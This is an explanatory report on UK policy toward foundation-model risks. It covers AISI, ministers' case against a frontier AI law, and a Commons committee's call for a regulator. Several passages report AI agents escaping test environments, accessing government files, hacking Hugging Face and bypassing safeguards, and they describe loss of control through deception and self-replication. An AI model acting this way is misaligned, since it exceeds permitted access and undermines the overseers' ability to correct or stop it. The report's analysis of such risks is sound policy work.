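# UK government policy on AI safety and security risks from foundation models

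## How Britain came to govern foundation models

A foundation model, also called a general-purpose model, is a large AI model trained on broad data so that people can use or adapt it for many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and many image generators run on foundation models. The United Kingdom has no law specific to them. As of December 2026, the government manages their risks by testing models with the developers' consent, applying wider laws on cyber security, online content and crime, and working towards an international agreement in 2027. This arrangement took shape in less than four years, under three prime ministers. Two of their governments, one Conservative and one Labour, argued for binding rules on the largest developers, but neither passed any.

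### One model, several risks

Frontier AI means the most capable foundation models at a given time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2024 may be ordinary by 2026. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, and withdraw it altogether. It loses these controls if it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model privately, retrain it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and pass on the altered copy.

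MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers increasingly release open-weight models, which will probably spread faster because they are cheap and easy to access. The most advanced models, open or closed, mostly come from firms headquartered in the United States and China. The committee considered these firms to be outside Britain's jurisdiction.

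A single foundation model raises several kinds of risk because it can be used for many different tasks. A model that can help a programmer find a flaw in a program can also help an intruder find it. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and filtering what users ask. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy from 2023 until July 2026, conceded in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the safeguards available then could not stop determined people from misusing models.

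Abusive content is the most familiar of these risks. A model that can draw convincing pictures of anybody can produce fake nudes of real people or images of child sexual abuse. A House of Lords committee under Baroness Stowell of Beeston ranked child abuse material, cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation above more distant dangers, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

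Ministers have changed their tone on cyber attacks within the past year. In April 2026 the technology secretary and the Cabinet Office minister responsible for security wrote to business leaders that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals. They warned that new models were becoming able to do work that once took rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). In late November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that investigators had not finished their work, so the AI link remains a suspicion.

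Biological misuse is harder to judge from outside government. The fear is that a model that knows biology well could help someone without specialist training make a weapon. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, on rogue actors' interest in using AI for biological weapons. Being interested in such a weapon is far from being able to make one, and measuring how much a model would help takes very sensitive knowledge. DSIT gave this as a reason for having a state testing body, since only governments can run such evaluations.

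Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. DSIT said this would be more likely if a system could deceive human operators, copy itself without help or adapt to attempts to intervene. In 2023 this was the disputed risk on the list. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, acknowledged that some AI risks were contentious, and Baroness Stowell warned against missing opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks".

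That description is now out of date. By November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had reported that AI agents, meaning models set up to act with little human direction, had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents do not amount to an AI system that people cannot stop, but some of the component behaviours have now occurred in practice. In 2023 DSIT had also suggested that testers might track whether AI could help create more powerful AI. Burnham now calls that prospect, known as recursive self-improvement, a "dangerous tipping point".

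Different bodies handle these risks. Police and the online safety regulator deal with abusive images, cyber agencies with intrusions, and the security services with weapons. Loss of control doesn't fit neatly within any existing regulator's remit. British policy since 2023 has largely been an argument about whether anyone needs authority over the models themselves, as well as over their uses.

### 2023: principles, a summit and an institute

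The first answer was no. On 29 March 2023, four months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Conservative government of Rishi Sunak published a white paper, a formal statement of policy to Parliament, under the title *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It contained five principles for AI in every sector, which Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists:

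- AI systems should be safe, secure and reliable
- organisations should be open, to a suitable degree, about their use of AI and able to explain its results
- AI should treat people fairly
- somebody should oversee each system and answer for it
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and obtain a remedy

Ministers asked existing regulators to apply the principles through guidance, at first without statutory force, instead of creating a new regulator or proposing a new law. A central government team monitored how the framework performed. Mishcon de Reya's *Government white paper proposes five principles for AI development and use* (2023) quotes the sentence that best explains the choice: "rushed attempts to regulate AI too early would risk stifling innovation."

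Besides being cautious, the government wanted to regulate the context in which people use AI rather than the technology itself. In a statement published by FE News, it acknowledged that foundation models have many applications, such as a chatbot that summarises a long article, and that their risks therefore vary hugely. On this view, the medicines regulator should deal with the risks of AI in medicine and the financial regulator with those in banking, because each understands the harms in its own field.

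The approach works well for a tool with one purpose but less well for a foundation model, whose developer finishes training it before anyone has decided what it will be used for. Hundreds of firms may then build on the model, and a fault in it appears in all their products at once. A financial regulator can discipline a bank that used the model, but it has no obvious power over the laboratory that made it. Some of the most serious risks come from individuals, with no regulated firm involved.

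In April 2023, ministers set up a small team of specialists, first called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce and later the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, it aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models.

In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the EU. According to a later progress report by the AI Safety Institute, the signatories agreed that AI "poses significant risks". The declaration didn't commit them to any particular rule. It mattered to Britain more for starting the practice of treating frontier AI as a matter for diplomacy, and it led to later summits.

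On 2 November the government turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The United States, Singapore and Google DeepMind agreed to work with it, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. DSIT tasked the institute with evaluating advanced models, carrying out basic safety research, and passing information between developers, governments and the public. Its stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

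The limits on the institute's role date from this founding document and still hold. DSIT wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". It would not certify any model as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one, and it would rely on information shared voluntarily. There was a case for these limits in 2023 because testing was immature. DSIT admitted that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a model's abilities or prove that its safeguards worked, so a certificate could have given false comfort. DSIT also noted that most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results. A public body with its own testers would give ministers a second opinion, and DSIT expected the institute's findings to inform later regulation.

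### Two governments argue for binding rules

In February 2024 the Sunak government replied to the consultation on its white paper. The reply, which DSIT published under the white paper's title, contained a ten-page section on new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. According to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, the reply made the case for "targeted binding requirements" on the small number of organisations that develop such systems, so that they would be accountable for making them safe enough. The government had chosen eleven months earlier to regulate uses of AI, and it now accepted that there was an argument for regulating some developers directly. It did not commit itself to a bill, and it lost office in July.

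Labour had promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and repeated the intention when it took power under Keir Starmer, but it never said what the rules would contain. *United Kingdom*, a survey of the field by the law firm Ashurst, found that the mood in government was moving towards light legislation and towards AI as a source of growth, and that it was still unknown what form any regulation of the "most powerful" models would take.

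In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). The technology secretary told MPs of the change in a letter of 24 February, published in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). In its announcement that month, the government emphasised weapons, cyber attacks and serious crime, and dropped bias and freedom of speech as areas of focus. In 2023 DSIT had listed biased outputs and effects on democracy among the institute's early priorities. The change of name brought no new legal powers.

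Ministers under Starmer worked on one concrete rule, compulsory testing of models before release, but that work lapsed in 2026 without producing a bill. Their last initiative on regulation followed the 2023 approach. On 28 January 2026 the technology secretary wrote to 19 regulators and asked each for a plan by May and a report every year after that. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer (Narayan, 2026), the plans were to show how regulators would enable safe innovation and adoption, and the reports were to cover how their approach had helped growth. The request was much more about removing obstacles than restraining developers.

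The present government has not revived the testing plan. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), which cited a BBC interview. Reynolds feared that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it legislated alone. Two months earlier the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The two statements are compatible only if ministers do not currently think a testing law is necessary.

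### Who is responsible now

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 (Times Higher Education, *DSIT's likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*, 2026) and abolished DSIT within days. The UK government argued in *Machinery of Government changes* that technology is the foundation of all industry, culture and public services rather than a sector of its own, so DSIT's functions belong in the departments where they can have most effect. Responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Online safety went to the culture department, which regained "digital" in its title.

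The details took longer. In September three ministers, Louise Haigh, Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, signed a letter that set out who had received what. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that a "small number of policy areas" still had no home and that some staff did not know where they would work. Putting the fact sheet and the letter together gives this division:

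| Department | Ministers | Main AI responsibilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cabinet Office, including the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet | Burnham, Narayan | AISI, AI strategy, the AI Taskforce, AI in the civil service |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade | Reynolds, Narayan | AI growth, investment and infrastructure, semiconductors |
| Digital, Culture, Media and Sport | Nandy | Online safety, oversight of the regulator Ofcom, cyber security policy |

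AISI therefore answers to the Cabinet Office, although its website still names DSIT. Some accounts place it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which is consistent because that office houses Number 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. The AI Taskforce in the table is a new strategy unit, unrelated to the 2023 taskforce. Lord Vallance chairs it, and a senior official, Ollie Ilott, leads it day to day, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

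Narayan holds a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department, and attends cabinet without being a full member (Government Technology, *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*). This is a promotion from a junior post at DSIT, but it may not bring more control. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, Ball (2026) questioned how much of the AI brief the minister would oversee day to day, and thought Burnham might have spread it too thinly for anyone to grasp.

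Opinion on the old department, DSIT, was mixed. The Institute for Government, a think tank, regarded its creation as a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, because it had brought related policies together. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the institute, told Ball's readers that DSIT suffered from low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress on important policies.

The reorganisation has an advantage and a drawback for managing the risks of foundation models. AISI's findings now have a shorter route to the prime minister, who alone can overrule other departments. But the two main bodies of law that bear on misuse, which cover cyber security and online content, are the responsibility of a different department from AISI's. When the government announced a set of protections against AI risks on 12 October, four bodies put their names to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps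 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026): the Cabinet Office, AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department. This shows that coordination on that scale is possible, but it takes time, and there might be little time to respond to a dangerous model.

On 30 November 2026, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI while giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. The prime minister would chair the new committee, which was to pursue the technology's opportunities and manage its dangers. A cabinet committee can settle disputes between departments and bind them to a decision, but only Parliament can give ministers legal powers over a developer. In the same announcement, the Prime Minister's Office listed £500 million of new money from the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the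 protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review.

### The instruments in December 2026

- AISI tests advanced models, in some cases before release, when developers agree to give it access.
- Existing regulators apply the five principles of 2023 in their own sectors, mainly through guidance.
- The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, makes online services assess and reduce illegal and harmful content.
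- Criminal law forbids the use of AI to create intimate images of people without their consent.
- The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by 30 November, would toughen duties on essential services and their suppliers.
- A National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, is to upgrade the country's cyber defences.
- The Manchester Compact is the agreement on AI safety that Britain wants from the G20 countries during its 2027 presidency.

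## The government's case: expertise and agreement abroad before a domestic AI law

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has given the fullest defence of managing frontier AI without a dedicated law. Jonathan Reynolds and Andy Burnham have added to it, though not always in the same terms. Ministers argue that a law achieves little unless the state understands what it is regulating. They also argue that a British law could lose the country access to the technology without reducing the danger, because foreign firms build the leading models and anyone can download many of the others. They conclude that Britain should build its expertise and defences, legislate against particular harms, and seek rules that bind several countries.

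### Inspectors and statutes

Narayan began his speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026 with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but these laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, which at first had four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people from a new technology takes "institutions with deep expertise" as well as new laws. He then praised AISI, which employs more than a hundred technical specialists.

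The history supports him on the need for inspectors, but it supports having them without powers more weakly. Mill owners had widely ignored the earlier factory acts, which left enforcement to local magistrates. The inspectors came with a new law, the Factory Act of 1833, which created their posts and gave them the right to enter a mill and question the people in it. AISI has no such right.

Narayan had made a more practical case to MPs on 8 July, when he was still a junior minister at DSIT. Charlie Maynard, a member of the Commons business committee, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI could not compel companies to hand over models before release. Narayan replied that legislation mattered less than the outcome, which was for Britain to understand the risks of models before the public could use them (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of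 the workforce*, 2026). To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had yet obtained early access by legislating for it. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He credited this to the skill of Britain's testers and argued that anyone who wanted to switch to a statutory route should show that it would do better.

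That is a reasonable place to put the burden of proof if the voluntary route works as well as Narayan believes. Maynard doubted that it does, citing a compressed testing period for two Anthropic models. Narayan replied that AISI had carried out a fairly full set of evaluations, and offered the committee more detail.

Ministers still want existing regulators to deal with most AI where people use it, as the 2023 white paper proposed. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan applied this approach to the "vast majority" of AI systems, which leaves room for exceptions, and frontier models are the obvious candidates. In May, according to Westminster Brief, he listed three measures to MPs: expertise inside government, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and robust regulation at the point of use.

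### Other countries' models

In July Narayan told the committee that none of the three companies was legally based in Britain or trained its models there. He blamed 15 years of failure by the British state and technology sector, and accepted that this limited what the government could do. He was not quite right about Google DeepMind, which began as a British company and has its headquarters in London, but belongs to the American group Alphabet.

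Open-weight models are harder to legislate for. Narayan said that Britain had "no statutory ambit" over openly released Chinese models. A British ban on using such a model would bind law-abiding firms, but a criminal abroad could still use it against British targets. Narayan agreed with Maynard that Britain could not stop American companies from releasing their models, and added that it could not stop the release of capable Chinese models either. He wanted the public debate to be about "understanding, mitigating and adapting, rather than simply containing".

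Reynolds concentrated on what the UK might lose by passing a law. In the BBC interview of 6 December 2026 in which he rejected compulsory testing, he said that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and then, after a delay, in China, so no country could solve the problem with a law of its own. He called it "counterproductive" to take a legal step and lose access to frontier models as a result (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also said that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks vanish, a phrase that Corbett (2026) also quotes in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*.

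The argument is about safety as well as the economy. Business Quarter reported Reynolds's concern that a law to slow development could deprive Britain of the technology it needs to deal with the risks. For example, if a developer withheld from Britain a model that finds software flaws, British hospitals could not use it to defend their computers, while attackers elsewhere might still have it.

However, people in government use "access" to mean two things. Reynolds was talking about whether British organisations could use the newest models. According to a Guardian report that Constantin cites, officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator. A company that cut off ordinary use would have to give up its British customers, but it could end AISI's early access just by ceasing to cooperate, so early access is probably much easier to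 lose.

Narayan himself called that position "very tenuous" in July. At the same hearing, Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to certain advanced models. A more serious dispute had arisen by October. Butcher (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models.

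The day after Butcher's report, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had been working with the laboratories and the US government to retain AISI's access. The talks had run from a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the United Nations General Assembly. AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

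These episodes justify some caution, because they show how easily access can fail. They also weaken the idea that Britain protects its access by not legislating, since the problems arose when it had no AI law. How developers treat countries that have such laws would be better evidence.

### Defences, narrow laws and the G20

If Britain cannot prevent dangerous models from existing, it can try to strengthen its defences. "Testing is good but clearly insufficient", Narayan told the Labour Party conference in September (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). In the October speech, he said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major cyber attack like Australia's recent healthcare breach (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent researching health statistics had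 accessed government files. Alongside the speech, the government extended the use of frontier AI to find weaknesses in its systems and took first steps towards a plan for incidents in which agents cause serious harm.

Narayan also told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Carrillo, 2026, *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*). No British law requires frontier model developers to follow that advice.

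Ministers do legislate when they can identify a particular harm. *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey, 2025) reports that in December 2025 the technology secretary told lawmakers to expect specific measures, such as protecting children online, rather than a general AI bill in the next session. At Imperial, Narayan took pride in banning the use of AI to create intimate images without consent and announcing a social media ban for under-16s. He also took credit for standing up to "the richest man in the world", evidently Elon Musk, and having the British position "upheld in practice".

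This boast is hard to reconcile with the argument about foreign developers, because it implies that Britain can influence a foreign company with British users. Ministers could reply that intimate images are a specific harm with victims a court can identify. A model's ability to help with a cyber attack, or to evade human control, may hurt nobody until long after release. Narrow laws suit visible harms much better, and leave less visible ones to testing and diplomacy.

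Unlike a British law, an international agreement could reach the countries where the leading developers are based, and it would remove the disadvantage of regulating alone. Narayan said in October that AISI would help to shape a shared understanding of technical standards. Without a way to verify claims about how developers build and run AI systems, countries would largely have to trust each other. Narayan also told Parliament that the government would explore how British expertise in hardware could help outsiders check such claims.

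According to Ahmed, Burnham has offered Britain as an honest broker between competing national interests and told the UN General Assembly that frontier laboratories are a "multiplier of risk". On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the Manchester Compact to turn this principle into guardrails, although the White House has reportedly urged G20 members to take a "hands off" approach to new global rules.

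In July, Narayan also made an argument about timing. He said Britain should first secure enough AI chips, then spread its purchases among more suppliers, and then build its own products in selected areas. If this worked, he expected Britain to have much more leverage in the next five years than in the previous 15 to 20, and so more ability to shape the technology. But AI can change a lot in five years. Constantin reported that by December 2026 AISI had found that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours.

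### Does copyright law already ban frontier models?

Narayan claimed at the Labour conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, he said Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" with the transformer architecture, the design behind today's chatbots. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

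The claim has some basis. Developers train language models on copies of vast amounts of text, much of it owned by others, and copying it in Britain without permission can infringe copyright. But John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, although acquiring rights over such large datasets is difficult and expensive in practice. Infringement is also unlikely to be a crime in these cases. Rights holders generally enforce copyright by suing, so a developer that trains on unlicensed text risks a lawsuit rather than a ban.

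The rule also doesn't help much when training happens abroad. Gregor Schmid, a partner at the law firm Taylor Wessing, considered Getty Images v Stability AI the closest British courts had come to testing the question. Getty, a picture agency, alleged that Stability AI had copied its images to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. By the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain and had dropped that claim.

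The lawyers' argument is stronger, and copyright would be a poor safety law even if Narayan were right. It would not stop a company that had licensed all its training data from building a dangerous model. Publishers could lift the supposed ban by agreeing a price, and the government has proposed relaxing the rules to let developers train on works unless the owners reserve their rights. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports strong opposition to those proposals from the creative industries.

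The shortage of data centres is no more reliable as a safeguard, because the government is trying to end it. In July Narayan called AI growth zones, where the state speeds up permission for data centres, "foundational" to British sovereignty. The rest of the government's case does not depend on the copyright claim, because it is based on the fact that other countries make the leading models.

### How the line moved in the autumn

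On 8 September the government declined to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligence. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. Later that month the AI minister, Narayan, wrote an article for the Times and sent Byrne a copy as a statement of the government's approach to AI regulation. In his covering letter of 23 September, he promised to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). By 1 October he was looking for a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (Politics Home, 2026).

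In the written statement of 12 October, Narayan said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess and manage the risks of their own products. It was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could cover loss of control as well as cyber risks, for instance through reports of near misses. A week later it tabled an amendment, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

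Smith (2026) criticised the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreting it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. MPs considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (Business Quarter, 2026).

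If Smith's reading is right, the amendment is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with Reynolds's interview. Reynolds was rejecting a general duty to test frontier models before release, whereas the bill protects essential services and might cover a developer as, for example, a critical supplier to an energy company. Still, an American developer might object to a British demand for tests under either arrangement. Ministers evidently don't consider the risk to access decisive in every case.

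Burnham's position on 30 November lay between the October amendment and the December interview. The prime minister put international principles first but kept the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations finish, according to Business Quarter. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, went further on 5 December, telling the Doha Forum that independent evaluation should become an established requirement for advanced models, including open-weight ones. She compared it with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Her proposal does not directly contradict Reynolds, who spoke the next day against making evaluation a legal duty in Britain, because an international agreement could contain the requirement.

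Ministers also differ about which risks to stress. In September Narayan was mainly concerned about cyber attacks, followed by biological and chemical misuse and models that exceed their instructions. He thought it took "quite significant and severe" leaps of logic to reach human extinction. In July he had called existential risk improbable but worth taking seriously because the impact would be so high. Burnham mainly stresses human control, while Reynolds, whose department promotes investment, talks most about access.

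None of them has ruled out a law completely. Narayan told MPs in July that putting AISI's access on a statutory footing might be "a helpful improvement" at some point, and in October he promised to legislate wherever necessary. But in these statements ministers did not say what test result, refusal by a developer or incident would make a law necessary.

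## The case for a frontier AI law with a regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain already needs a frontier AI law. Its 11 members (seven Labour, two Conservative and two Liberal Democrat) published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. They want a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause the training of a frontier model and stop its deployment.

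The committee calls AISI's work "invaluable" but objects to its dependence on the goodwill of the companies it tests. Goodwill does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that a company will disclose an incident. As of December 2026, if AISI considers a model unsafe and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what happens. The committee thinks a government that answers to Parliament should make decisions about acceptable risk.

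The committee presents this as a policy for growth. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual labour productivity growth over the next decade, worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year. Those gains depend on people adopting AI, and the committee argues that they won't adopt it if they don't trust it. That is a plausible answer to ministers who treat safety rules mainly as an economic burden. But the OECD figures estimate AI's effect on productivity, not whether a regulator would raise trust or whether distrust is what holds adoption back.

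### The hearing of 13 October

Three weeks before the hearing, the committee wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and published *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), which lists some of the questions it might ask. They cover whether a company should decide for itself if its model is powerful enough to need independent testing, whether it would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and what would stop competition between companies or countries from driving safety standards down.

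MPs heard from former insiders first, so that they could put this evidence to the companies an hour later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told MPs that the industry was building ever more powerful models without knowing how to control them. He called its tolerance of risk "catastrophically high", as Koopman (2026) reported in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*. He also said he felt pressure to soften his public statements, and that OpenAI had stopped staff from publishing some internal research and forecasts. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, said that people inside the company resisted calling its technology "dangerous".

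Testimony from people who left a company over its conduct has limits, and Adler, who left in late 2024, acknowledged that the culture may have changed since. The allegation about unpublished research matters more than the general warnings because the voluntary system relies on companies to disclose what they find. If a company can withhold its staff's findings on risk, the government may not know those findings exist.

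*AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists the second panel's witnesses as Lord Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said afterwards that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed to keep people safe (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Byrne wants new rules, so his summary is not neutral. If he is right, the disagreement makes a common voluntary standard unlikely, but it would also make a law harder to draft, since MPs could not just write down what the industry already accepts.

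Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, appeared last, alongside senior officials from the Cabinet Office and the business department. According to Byrne, officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when it would act. That fits Breese's report five days earlier that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

### Thresholds, access and verification

The committee found ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each. The first is that no British law defines which abilities make a model unacceptably dangerous, so each developer sets its own limits. The committee wants the government to define the harms and the level of risk it will accept. If AISI found today that a model could guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen, it could warn the developer and ministers, but no rule would determine whether that was too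 much help. A public threshold would determine this and let companies know the limit before they start training.

AISI tests models in voluntary collaboration with developers and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, Narayan told Parliament. In 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access. Ministers were still reluctant to discuss individual companies in January 2026. When an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on testing.

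The committee wants a statutory power of access to models. Developers covered by the law could then no longer refuse access, and the rules could set how long testers have with a model before its launch. Parliament could also find out whether a company had complied, which it cannot reliably do now.

Access to a model is not enough to check all of a company's safety claims, because some concern its staff, its computers or how it uses AI internally. The committee therefore also wants independent verification. A dispute that began nine days after the committee reported shows why such verification is difficult.

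Anthropic had given METR, an independent evaluator, access to internal data and documents so it could assess how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research. The public version of METR's report is redacted, and on 27 November Byrne asked for the full text.

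Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, its head for the UK and Ireland, said the omitted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026) wrote in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026) and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He said the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

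White's reason against publication is better than Byrne allowed, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the technology harder to control. But it applies much less to showing the material to a regulator whose staff would face penalties for leaking it. Anthropic had also invited the evaluator in and broadly agreed with the findings. A less cooperative company might never have commissioned the study.

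### From the laboratory to release

A law that covered only public releases would miss some of the danger. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, so the harm came from inside a developer's own operation. The committee therefore wants controls on training and internal use, with enforceable containment. A developer might have to show that a test environment can contain a dangerous model before running it there, and might also have to limit what a new model can do on the company's own computers. Closing this gap would probably intrude more on laboratories' daily work than closing any of the other nine.

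The committee wants developers to produce evidence that a model is safe before they release it. Unlike giving AISI access, this puts the burden of proof on the company. AISI may have a few weeks to test a model that its developer has studied for months, and the company can currently release it even if AISI hasn't finished. Under an evidence rule, the developer would first have to set out what it had tested, what went wrong and why the remaining risk was acceptable.

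The committee's summary refers to "safety-proof evidence", but no one can provide this because evaluations cannot prove that safeguards work. A workable law would have to require good evidence and allow for some uncertainty.

Mandatory incident reporting is the least radical item on the list. The committee's September questions to the companies suggest which incidents might count as serious: deceptive behaviour by a model, people or models getting round safeguards, unauthorised replication, and signs that human control might be failing. A developer with a duty to report these would have to tell ministers if a model escaped, even if it chose not to tell the public. Of the gaps in the current system, this is the one the government has come closest to closing, with its idea of near-miss reports under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

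If a report or a test revealed something alarming, nobody in Britain would have a specific power to make the developer stop. The committee wants a regulator to have that power. Peers also asked in September for a "kill switch" on powerful AI systems used in the UK, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. If a model runs on a company's servers, the regulator could order the company to cut off British users or withdraw a feature until it had fixed a fault. The power to pause training would have less effect for now, because the leading developers train their models abroad.

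An order to stop would also be useless for an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. The committee calls publishing such a model "irreversible release" and wants stronger safeguards for it. This implies a stricter test before publication, because the developer cannot correct a mistake afterwards. Such a test would matter for a British company or university that planned to publish a powerful model, but it would do little about a Chinese model.

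### Liability and whistleblowers

The committee considers liability and redress inadequate. If criminals used a model to break into a hospital's computers after the model's developer had ignored warnings about weak safeguards, the hospital could try to sue for negligence. But it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and that the break-in would have failed without the model. Britain's main law on defective products dates from 1987, and lawyers dispute how far it covers software. Clearer rules would give victims a route to compensation and developers a financial reason to be careful. They would work badly for the worst outcomes, such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

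The last gap is protection for whistleblowers, and Kokotajlo's evidence explains why it is on the list. A regulator can demand documents only if it has some idea they exist, and staff are often the only people who can tell it. British law already protects workers who disclose certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, but much of what worries AI researchers is lawful, such as training a model that they think nobody can control. New protections could cover warnings of that kind, and a regulator would give staff an alternative to going to the press. The protections would help people employed in Britain most, since a researcher in San Francisco would still depend largely on American law.

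### Why the regulator would be separate from AISI

ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed giving AISI the power to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. This might seem simpler than creating a new regulator, because AISI already has the specialists and a new body would take time to build.

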